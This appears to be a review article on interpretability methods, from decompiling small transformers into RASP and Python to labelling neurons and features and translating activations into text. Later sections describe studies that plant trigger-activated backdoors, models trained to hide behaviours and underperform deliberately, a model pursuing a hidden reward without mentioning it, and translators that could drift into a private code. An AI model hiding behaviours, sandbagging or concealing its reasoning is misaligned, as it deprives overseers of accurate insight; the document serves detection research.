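| aggregate | averages the values at the marked positions | the weighted average that attention computes |
| elementwise operations | change the value at each position separately | the feed-forward layers between attention steps |

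Here are two RASP programs for a list of ages:

```
everyone = select(1, 1, ==)
program1 = aggregate(everyone, tokens if tokens > 17 else 0)

adults   = select(tokens, 17, >)
program2 = aggregate(adults, tokens)
```

In RASP, `tokens` stands for the input. For the ages 10, 20 and 30, the first program replaces 10 with 0 and averages 0, 20 and 30 to get 16.7, as `average_age` does. The second averages only 20 and 30 to get 25. The function and its false description as "the average age of adults" therefore differ in whether the condition on age changes the values themselves or which values are averaged.

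RASP suits tasks that a person could program in an ordinary language. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in it.

### Weights compiled from known programs

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. Researchers can then test a method for explaining networks by comparing its output with the original program.

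Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used Tracr to produce training data. They generated random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, threw out the faulty ones and compiled the rest, which gave them about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights. They then trained a translator to go from the weights back to the program. Its design comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, but it takes in grids of weights where Whisper takes in sound. On 1,000 new programs:

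- 91% of the translator's outputs were valid RASP
- 73% behaved the same as the original program
- 26% were identical to it

Many of the differences were harmless. One original program took the absolute value of a count, while the translator's version replaced negative numbers with zero. A count is never negative, so both operations leave it unchanged.

The 73% may be slightly too high, because the translator could sometimes get a program's behaviour right without recovering its method. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the training data, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs.

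Compiled weights are much easier to translate than trained ones because they are mostly zeros arranged in clear patterns, whereas training produces dense weights with no obvious structure. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that transformers compiled by Tracr use only hard attention, so each position either uses another position or ignores it completely. It also describes later attempts to make compiled weights more realistic, including a collection of 86 programs.

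The translator's size is another obstacle. Thurnherr and Riesen's translator had about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it could translate, so at the same ratio, a network with a billion weights would need a translator with a trillion. The output is also still hard to read, and a person can need several minutes to work out what one of these short RASP programs does.

*Learning Transformer Programs* avoids the translation problem by training a modified transformer that a conventional program can convert into readable code. The method could help someone who is about to train a network, but it can't explain one that already exists.

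### Decompiling networks that learned from examples

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked only with small transformers, each trained in the ordinary way on a single task. Their method rewrites the network's own arithmetic as a program and then shortens that program, without training a translator.

**Rewriting the network.** A transformer computes everything from two things, the input's tokens (here, single characters or numbers) and their positions. The team therefore expresses every later step in terms of tokens and positions, using its own version of RASP. One step doesn't fit, a rescaling called layer normalization. It divides a list of activations by how spread out they are, which changes with every input. The team assumes that a constant can take its place:

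```
layer normalization:  (x − mean of x) / (spread of x) × scale + shift
replacement:          (x − mean of x) × new scale + shift
```

If this replacement is exact, the rewritten program provably gives the same outputs as the network. In practice the replacement is approximate, so the team adjusts the constants to keep the outputs close to the network's.

The exact program can be enormous. Suppose each layer has four attention heads, units that each compute their own attention pattern. The program begins with two variables, tokens and positions. Each head can pass on either one, so after the first layer there are 11 variables: the original two, eight from the heads and one from the feed-forward step. A head in the first layer can compare variables in 2 × 2 = 4 ways, and a head in the second layer can compare them in 11 × 11 = 121 ways. For the task of finding the most frequent character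 in a string, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines.

**Removing what has little effect.** The team replaces parts of the computation with zeros or constants and removes the parts that hardly affect the predictions. For the larger networks, it works in stages so it never has to write out the full program.

The remaining operations are still grids of numbers or small networks. Where possible, the team replaces each one with a simple operation from a fixed list, such as "select the position with the same token" or "select the position just before this one". It keeps a replacement only if the program still behaves like the network.

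A program passes if every prediction in its output matches the network's on at least 90% of inputs. The team then picks the shortest program that passes.

For the task of finding the most frequent character, the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program both shrank to three lines. The short program calculates each character's share of the string, uses the shares as scores, and predicts the character with the highest score.

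#### A program for matching brackets

Another network learned which characters can come next in a string of brackets that are nested at most four deep. Its extracted program has four steps:

1. Average over all the positions so far. This gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins every string.
2. Apply a function to these shares.
3. Use the results as scores for the possible next characters.
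4. Turn each score into a yes or a no.

For the marker followed by `(()`, the shares are 0.25 for the marker, 0.5 for opening brackets and 0.25 for closing ones. The program has only these shares, but the marker occurs exactly once, so its share is that of a single character. The share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing ones by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, or one character, so one bracket is still open. The string can therefore continue with either kind of bracket, but it can't end yet.

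The function in the second step didn't match anything on Huang and colleagues' list. They worked out what it does from its results on sample inputs, 11 of which they show. That step is therefore less certain than the others, whose operations are explicit in the program.

#### Which networks the method can decompile

The team trained each network on inputs of up to 50 tokens and then tested it on inputs of 51 to 150. Decompilation worked only for tasks on which a network still performed well on the longer inputs:

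| Kind of task | Decompiled, of those that generalized to longer inputs | Decompiled, of those that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as matched brackets | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Huang and colleagues expected this, because a network that has learned a short general rule should work on inputs of any length. They suspect that the other networks rely on complicated shortcuts that no short program can describe. That seems plausible, but it limits the method's usefulness, because people particularly need explanations of networks that fail on unfamiliar inputs.

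A failed decompilation is also weak evidence that a network generalizes badly. Of the 11 tasks where decompilation failed, five had networks that generalized well. The failure can come from the method itself, which worked on networks for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed at the layer normalization step on the network for depth 3.

A decompiled program counts as successful if it matches the network on 90% of random inputs, so it can still miss a rare exception, such as a security hole that one phrase triggers.

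The extracted program is source code, so people can describe it in words and test the description as they would for ordinary code, for example by changing a line or rebuilding the program from the description. These tests would only compare the description with the extracted program, so they would not detect a mismatch between that program and the network.

The team doubts that a whole language model could be translated into a simple RASP program, but suggests it may contain small ones for particular tasks. One extracted program copies a string by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating whatever came after it. Other researchers have found the same mechanism in real language models.

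### Turning recurrent networks into Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, had already decompiled recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. Between items, such a network keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which serves as its memory. The team's method, MIPS, works as follows:

1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task with perfect test accuracy.
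2. Simplify its weights without changing its behaviour, for example by rounding a weight of 0.998 to 1.
3. Collect the hidden states from many inputs and group those that are nearly the same.
4. Label each group with bits or whole numbers, and make a table of how the labels change with each new input.
5. Find short formulas that reproduce the table, and write them as a Python program.

For a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four groups. Two bits are enough to label them, one for the digit to write down and one for the digit to carry. The resulting Python program adds numbers the way people do on paper. A proof in Dafny shows that the program gives the right answer for any two binary numbers, but the proof doesn't cover the network, which could still make a mistake on a very long number.

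MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to guess each program from example inputs and outputs, solved 30. Newer language models would probably do much better, but a program guessed from examples describes the task and can't show how a particular network carries it out. The 62 tasks include only those that the networks learned perfectly, so these results don't show how MIPS would handle a network that makes mistakes.

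Some failures came from noise that put a few wrong numbers in the table. Others came from networks that used continuous quantities, which don't fall into separate groups. MIPS failed for this reason on a network that finds the most frequent number in a list, although Huang and colleagues needed only three lines for almost the same task. Their version of RASP has averages built in, while MIPS looks for bits and whole numbers. Whether a network has a short program can therefore depend on the language the program is written in.

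A correct program can still be a poor explanation. Before the team simplified the weights, the program for adding the last five numbers was full of constants such as 198 and 483. Afterwards, it stored the last five numbers and added them up.

### Describing what fine-tuning changed

A language model is too large for these methods, but a change to it may be simple enough to describe in a sentence. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a trained model to a new task, subject or style. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may already know what the original does and want to know only what fine-tuning changed. The fine-tuning data would help, but it is often secret or too large to read.

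Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a translator to describe such changes. They manufactured the training pairs:

1. Choose a topic, such as the NBA, the American basketball league.
2. Have a language model answer questions as a fan of that topic.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on these answers, so that it brings up the topic only when a message begins with a secret code.
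4. Save the change in the weights, with the topic as its true description.

The researchers made 4,760 weight changes, each with a different topic, and kept 100 of them for testing. The translator is an adapter, a small set of extra weights. A researcher attaches it to the fine-tuned model and asks, "What topic were you trained on?" The changed weights are part of the network that writes the answer, not an input to the adapter.

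In another experiment, the team fine-tuned copies of the model on invented news stories that all expanded on one headline, and trained an adapter to recover the headline. The table gives an AI judge's average scores, from 1 to 5, for the small model Qwen3-4B:

| Who answers | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| With the adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
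| With the adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Each adapter worked well on new examples of the kind of change it was trained on, but was almost useless on the other kind. The topic adapter also worked when the secret code was an invisible character that was not in its training data (4.66).

Adapters trained to report the three digits of the secret code got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that this may be a harder problem, and compare it to a function that returns "yes" for only one password, which it stores in scrambled form. Anyone who reads the function can see that "yes" is a possible result, but not which password produces it.

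Without the condition, a correct description can look false. If the adapter reports that a model brings up the NBA, a reviewer who asks the model ordinary questions would probably never see it do so. When the team tried to identify the topics from answers to 20 ordinary questions, without the code, the average score was only 1.38.

#### More kinds of planted behaviour

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and to eight kinds of behaviour. Some models gave wrong answers unless the user supplied a password, and others played down safety risks. After the usual training, the team trained the adapter further to give accurate reports rather than invented ones.

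The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours and trained not to admit them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool. The adapter had not been trained on models like these, and it generalized better than earlier adapters.

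The adapter was less successful with a model that had learned 52 behaviours, all aimed at getting high scores from a reward model, a network that grades answers during training. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. None of its answers mentioned their shared aim. A reader would get a list of true but separate facts, like a line-by-line explanation of code that leaves out its purpose.

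False reports are a bigger problem. When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, the adapter still tends to make it claim some of them, especially if the model has had no fine-tuning. In a test for models that deliberately underperform, 33% of the reports from two such models mentioned underperforming, but so did 16% of the reports from models with other hidden behaviours. Such a report is a reason to test the model, but it doesn't establish that the model underperforms deliberately.

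The adapter may work mostly by helping the model produce reports it can already nearly produce. In a test on a smaller model, adding the same list of numbers to the activations at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the model examines itself in any strict sense.

#### Changes that nobody planted

Planted behaviours are probably easier to report than accidental ones, because thousands of training examples push the model towards the same behaviour. An accidental behaviour can be a side effect of fine-tuning. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on customer service conversations and find that it refuses fewer dangerous requests, although none of the conversations were about danger.

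*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studied side effects like this in 213 fine-tuned versions of two models, downloaded from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The researchers gave 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories to each version and to its original model, and an AI judge scored how far each answer complied. The change in the average score determined which description counted as true, such as "slightly riskier" on cyberattacks.

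They also designed an adapter that handles the original model's computation and the fine-tuning's contribution separately. The table shows how often each method correctly identified a model as safer, riskier or unchanged. All the fine-tuned models in this test were new to the methods, and some of the categories were too:

| Method | Known categories, Qwen3 | Known categories, Gemma 3 | New categories, Qwen3 | New categories, Gemma 3 |
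|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the fine-tuned model directly | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always give the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Earlier kind of adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The new adapter had the highest accuracy throughout, but for new categories on Gemma 3 it was less than a percentage point better than always giving the same answer. Accuracy can be high for a constant answer even though it never identifies the less common changes. On new categories, the adapter's F1, averaged over the three possible answers, was 43.5 on Qwen3, compared with 21.7 for the constant answer, but only 26.3 compared with 22.5 on Gemma 3.

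A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, did nearly as well as the adapters on some tests and better on others, so Yoshida and colleagues accept that these results alone don't show a practical advantage for adapters. Unlike a probe, an adapter can write a report. The new adapter's reports scored higher than those from the earlier kind, but a language model wrote the reference reports and an AI judge did the scoring.

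The study got its true descriptions by running the models on harmful requests. Anyone worried about those 13 categories could run the same requests and get a more reliable answer than the adapter's. An adapter would save time for someone with hundreds of models to check. It would be most valuable for finding side effects that nobody has thought to test for, but without a test, there is no true description to train the adapter on or to check its report against.

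## Labelling a network's parts in words and running the model on the labels

An adapter that reports what fine-tuning changed does not explain the rest of the model. To explain the model itself, researchers have divided it into small parts and written a label for each one, as a documentation tool describes a repository one function at a time. The simplest part to label is a neuron, a single unit in a feed-forward layer. A neuron computes one number for each input token (in a language model, a word or piece of a word) and fires when that number is above zero.

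### Explain, predict, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Other researchers adopted the method, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one version:

1. Run the network on 50,000 short pieces of text and record how strongly the neuron fires on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
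2. Take the 20 pieces on which it fires most strongly, show five of them to GPT-4 with the numbers, and ask for a label.
3. Give another model the label and ten new pieces, five on which the neuron fires strongly and five chosen at random. Have it predict the number for each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. This is the label's score.

Suppose a neuron's numbers for the four words "the dog barked loudly" are 0, 10, 0 and 2. Given the label "dogs", a model predicts 0, 9, 0 and 0. The correlation between the actual and predicted numbers is 0.98. It would still be 0.98 if the model predicted 0, 3, 0 and 0, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation.

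OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of its team's labels scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. Even a high score reflects only how well a label describes the texts that make a neuron fire, not what the neuron does next. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might help the network capitalize the next word or count sentences, and "full stops" would be the right label in either case.

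### Testing the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing things that fit each label, and searched a large collection of text for other things that made the neuron fire. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the examples that fitted its label, and only 50% of the examples it fired on fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

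Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but this error can lower the score only if one of the five random pieces of text contains "2001". If one piece in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that happening is about 0.5%. Among these 300 labels, higher scores did not go with better results in the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

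The team also tested whether the network uses a neuron for what its label describes. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, setting it to the value it has when the prompt contains 2000 instead should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, swapping the values of neurons chosen by their labels worked no better than swapping those of random neurons.

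The labels were part of the problem, because neurons chosen by measuring their activity did much better. But even these worked only in groups of hundreds, and the team found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. Single neurons may therefore be the wrong parts to label.

Vague wording was another problem. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to". The label "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza, and anyone testing the label has to assume one or the other. Huang and colleagues suggest that such explanations might be better written in a programming language.

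### Features in place of neurons

The usual explanation for neurons with several unrelated meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features then have to overlap, and each neuron takes part in many of them, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. Two neurons, for example, could represent three topics:

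| Topic of the text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1 | 0 |
| pizza | 0 | 1 |
| years | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A fires on texts about dogs and on texts about years, so someone who saw only the dog texts might label it "dogs". The network can still distinguish the two topics by using neuron A together with a second neuron. It would confuse them only on a text about both dogs and pizza, which is rare.

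A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate the overlapping features. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, give the formulas:

```
z  = f(W_enc h + b_enc)      h  = the original activation
h' = W_dec z + b_dec         z  = the features, mostly zeros
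                             h' = the rebuilt activation
```

Training makes `h'` as close to `h` as possible while keeping `z` sparse. In the example above, `z` would have three numbers, one per topic. A text about years would give 0, 0 and 1, and the decoder would turn these back into 1 and 1. Researchers can then label each of the three features separately.

A transcoder has the same design, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. It can therefore replace the layer in the model, which makes its features steps in the computation.

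Features are usually easier to label than neurons, but their labels still fit best where a feature fires strongly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) reports that features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet become less specific as they fire more weakly. Weak activity may represent a topic that is only possibly present. The labels may also have been slightly wrong all along, with strong examples hiding the error.

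### Labels that are too broad

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using labels. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 texts on which the feature fired, had the model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts made the feature fire. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard labelling test, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

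When people compared the new texts that had failed with the original examples, they rated 79% of the new texts indistinguishable, close to the 83% for real examples, so flaws in the new texts did not explain the failures. A feature with an accurate-looking label such as "harmful requests" may therefore respond to only some harmful requests, and anyone who used it to detect them would miss the rest.

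In early trials, Tian and colleagues gave the language model an automatically generated label along with the examples. The features then fired on fewer of the new texts, apparently because the labels were too general. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of such labels. One feature was labelled "web development instructions" but responded to the programming language Dart, and texts written from the label never made it fire. Another was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

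Label scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that most of the variation in these scores comes from choices in the labelling procedure. BLEU scores are hard to compare for a similar reason, because BLEU has many versions.

### Labels from weights

Example texts show only how a part of the network responded to those texts. The part's weights determine how it responds to any text, so several teams have tried to label parts from their weights.

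*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method for listing the separate meanings in a neuron's weights. The weights can be converted into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. If the neuron has one clear meaning, a few related words get extreme scores and the rest stay close to zero, whereas several meanings make the scores more even. ROTATE searches for a direction close to the neuron's weights that gives a few words extreme scores. It then hides those words and searches again, up to 50 times.

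This search needs no example texts, but the labels depend on texts as well as on the weights. A language model writes each label from the direction's top words and from texts that match the direction.

The team counted a label as faithful if texts written to fit it made the neuron fire significantly more strongly than neutral texts did. Between 46% and 71% of ROTATE's labels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 34% to 49% for the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders. This is an improvement, but many of ROTATE's labels still failed a fairly easy test.

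ROTATE's combined descriptions of whole neurons were most useful for moderately strong activity. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by how strongly they made a neuron fire, an AI judge preferred them to an elaborate set of example-based descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the texts that made a neuron fire most strongly, ROTATE nearly tied with a simpler method that combined examples with the neuron's top words. This makes sense, since methods that learn from the strongest examples should do best on them.

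Meng and colleagues trained a language model to label a feature from its direction alone. The largest version's labels agreed with 56% of those in a broad sample, while the smallest version's never agreed with more than 17%. However, the models learned from labels that other models had written from example texts, so they may have copied the faults in those labels, just as code translators copy outdated comments. General models can also read some weights without special training. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the part of a small network that copies text in 15 out of 15 runs.

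### Running a layer on its labels

A stricter test removes part of the network and uses that part's label instead. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, did this to one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. This resembles a round trip on code, except that a model reads the labels while the network runs, and nobody writes a new program.

1. They trained a transcoder to imitate the sixth feed-forward layer. It has 32,768 features, and only the 32 strongest are active at any token.
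2. They labelled every feature in a sentence, using the procedure from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).
3. For each text, they gave the language model Llama 3 8B one label at a time and asked how strongly the last token matched it, from 0 to 9.
4. They kept the 32 strongest predictions, passed them to the transcoder's decoder, and let the rest of the network finish its work.

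The labels therefore determined only which features fired and how strongly, and the decoder's weights still determined how each feature affected the output. Even so, 10,000 texts required about 327 million predictions.

Llama's raw predictions were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose corrected them feature by feature. If a feature fires on one token in 1,000, the correction keeps the top thousandth of Llama's predictions for that feature and sets the rest to zero. It then rescales the predictions it kept to match the feature's usual strengths.

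They measured the damage by the model's loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the actual next word. Using the transcoder without labels raised the loss to that of a Pythia model trained on a quarter of the data. Predicting all the features from their labels raised it to that of a model trained on 10% to 15% of the data, about as much as deleting the layer's output did.

Replacing only some of the features didn't make the method work. Starting with the best-scoring labels gave a loss close to that of deleting the same share of the transcoder, and choosing labels at random gave a higher loss. Without the correction, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. A sparse autoencoder in the same position gave similar results.

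One variant did better than deletion, but it corrected the predictions using the features' true activity on the test texts, which nobody would have in normal use. Paulo and Belrose expect a correction based on around 100,000 texts to work about as well, but they could not afford to try it. The labels therefore carried some information about the features, though too little to run the layer.

### Thousands of false alarms

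The main problem was specificity, the share of inactive features that the labels correctly leave switched off. At any token, 32 features are active and 32,736 are not. At 99% specificity, 1% of the inactive features, or about 327, are wrongly on. Even if the labels also identify all 32 active features, only 32 out of 359 are right:

| Specificity | Features wrongly switched on | Largest possible share that are right |
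|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

The labels' actual specificity was around 80%. Keeping only the 32 strongest predictions limits the number of false alarms, but those 32 may not be the right ones. The correction also switches off many features that should be on.

Ordinary tests hide this problem because they use far too many positive examples. Paulo and Belrose chose the best labels using scores from 100 texts on which the feature fired and 100 on which it didn't. A label that was right on 80% of each group would look respectable on such a test. But a typical feature fires on only about one token in 1,000, so in ordinary text only about one in 250 of that label's predictions that the feature fires would be right.

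So a label can correctly describe where a feature fires but still be too broad to run the model on. The label "web development" distinguishes a text about Dart from recipes and football reports, but in a running model it also switches the feature on for all other web pages.

The same two researchers found a similar pattern in the larger Gemma 2 9B, in an experiment published by the research group EleutherAI. About 50 of its autoencoder's 131,000 features are active at once, so labels that correctly rejected 90% of inactive features would still wrongly switch on about 13,000. The labels also identified only about 40% of the active features. Their predictions of how strongly a feature fired had a correlation of about 0.2 with the true strength.

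The problem could be the model that reads the text, as with round trips on code. But replacing Llama 3.1 8B with a model almost nine times as large raised the share of active features found from 42% to only 44%, which suggests that the labels were the main problem. Both models are old, though, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the full experiment with a current model.

### Tighter labels and programs

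Paulo and Belrose propose writing labels from pairs of very similar features, so the labeller has to describe how they differ. They also want labels to identify where a feature does not fire and how strongly it fires elsewhere.

Two later studies of image-processing networks support this. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a model that saw only images on which a neuron fired strongly wrote broader labels than one that also saw similar images on which the neuron didn't. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) had a model predict which images would make a feature fire. The model did better with example images than with a label, even though it had written the label itself, and adding images on which the feature's activity was low helped substantially. A model evidently loses some of what the examples contain when it puts them into words.

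Tests of labels also need closely related texts for comparison. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checks labels on texts where a similar feature fires but the labelled one doesn't. A label like "web development" could easily pass a test that uses random texts but fail this one.

The closest later improvement on the rewriting experiment uses code. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, worked with attention heads. They showed a language model examples of which tokens a head looks at and had it write a Python program to reproduce the pattern from the text alone. To compare a program with a head, they used the overlap between the two patterns:

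```
overlap = sum of the smaller weight at each pair of tokens
          / sum of the larger weight at each pair of tokens
```

If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the first, a program that puts all of its attention on the previous token scores 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. The team wrote programs for 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150 in total. They then ran three of the models with some heads replaced by programs, starting with the best matches.

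Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by as little as 16% on average. In GPT-2 and Llama 3B, replacing heads did less damage than deleting them at every proportion tested. In TinyLlama, this was true only once about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Replacing up to 30% or 40% of the heads did not significantly harm the models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

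Code has clear advantages here because a program gives an exact weight for every token, so no second model has to interpret a phrase like "related to", and running the program takes almost no compute. But the experiment doesn't prove that code is better than English at the same task, because Hayes and colleagues replaced attention patterns and Paulo and Belrose replaced features in a feed-forward layer. The programs also leave part of each head unexplained, since they determine which tokens it attends to but the original weights still determine what information it passes on.

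The match between a head and its program can also be partly accidental. For about 96% of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head. Many programs simply attend to the first token, and some of the heads they replace do so little that deleting them is nearly harmless. A substantial share of heads overlap with their best program by less than 60%, and Hayes and colleagues blame these heads for most of the damage that occurs when more heads are replaced.

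## Translating a network's internal states into text

A feature's label has to fit every text on which the feature fires. A newer kind of translator describes a single activation, meaning all the numbers in one layer of a language model at one token, and can write a different passage for each one. It doesn't require dividing the network into features first. But activations, like weights, don't come with true descriptions that could be used to train the translator.

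### Questions with known answers

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the content themselves. In LatentQA, a method from Pan and colleagues, a conversation might begin with a request for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The researchers record an activation from later in the conversation and train a translator to answer questions about it. If asked how the assistant engages the user, the translator should mention paradoxes and quantum mechanics. Karvonen and colleagues call such translators activation oracles, and found that they answer better after some initial training in reconstructing text from activations.

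For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained oracles of this kind and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10%. The oracles also gave confident but invented answers. When the team asked one about a model's reply on bypassing electronic locks, it gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

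The question itself can suggest the answer. The mention of Russian in a question could be the only reason an oracle says that a model treats a user as Russian. Researchers also have to think of the right question, which is hard when they don't know why a model behaved strangely.

### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders, which the same team at Anthropic published in May 2026, need neither questions nor known answers. They use a round trip, as in the tests on code, but start from an activation instead of a program:

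1. The model under study reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one token, in a layer somewhere between the middle and the end.
2. The translator, a copy of that model, receives the activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the recorded layer, reads only the explanation and produces a new list of numbers.
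4. Training compares the two lists and adjusts both copies to bring them closer together.

The loss is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The team reports results as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

```
loss = average of ‖h − h'‖²         h  = the original activation
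                                    h' = the activation rebuilt from the text

FVE  = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − m‖²    m = the average activation
```

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Suppose there are three activations, each a single number: 2, 4 and 6. Guessing the average, 4, each time gives squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, which total 8. If the reconstructor produces 3, 4 and 5, the squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, which total 2, so the FVE is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75.

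The reconstructor learns by ordinary training because the right output is known. The translator needs reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results without showing it a correct text. In the versions for public models, the translator writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

### Keeping the text readable

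The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English, so the translator and reconstructor could develop a private code that no person can read. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved.

To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The translator learns to write these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

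During the main training, a penalty discourages the translator from choosing words very differently than it did after the warm start. The explanations are also shorter than many of the texts the model has read, so the translator can't copy those texts in full, though it sometimes quotes whole sentences.

The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the training steps adds about the same improvement, so progress slows as training goes on.

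To check for a private code, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the writing got steadily worse during training.

FVE compares lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether claims are true, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the claims are true. The warm start also introduces biases, because the translator first learned from lists that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the text alone, guessing what the activations contained.

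### Editing an explanation to change a rhyme

Since the reconstructor can turn any text into an activation, researchers can edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The explanation at the line break, before the model had started the second line, already mentioned a rabbit many times, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

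The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the team added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break:

```
new h = h + a × ‖h‖ × d / ‖d‖     d = rebuilt from edited text
                                      − rebuilt from original text
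                                  a = strength of the change
```

When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense. Completely replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 when done at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

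The result is weaker evidence of a plan than it appears, because adding a "mouse" direction might make any model more likely to write "mouse", regardless of any plan.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations did. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't tell the model to choose an odd number, so the effect can't come from just making a word more likely. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's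 public service.

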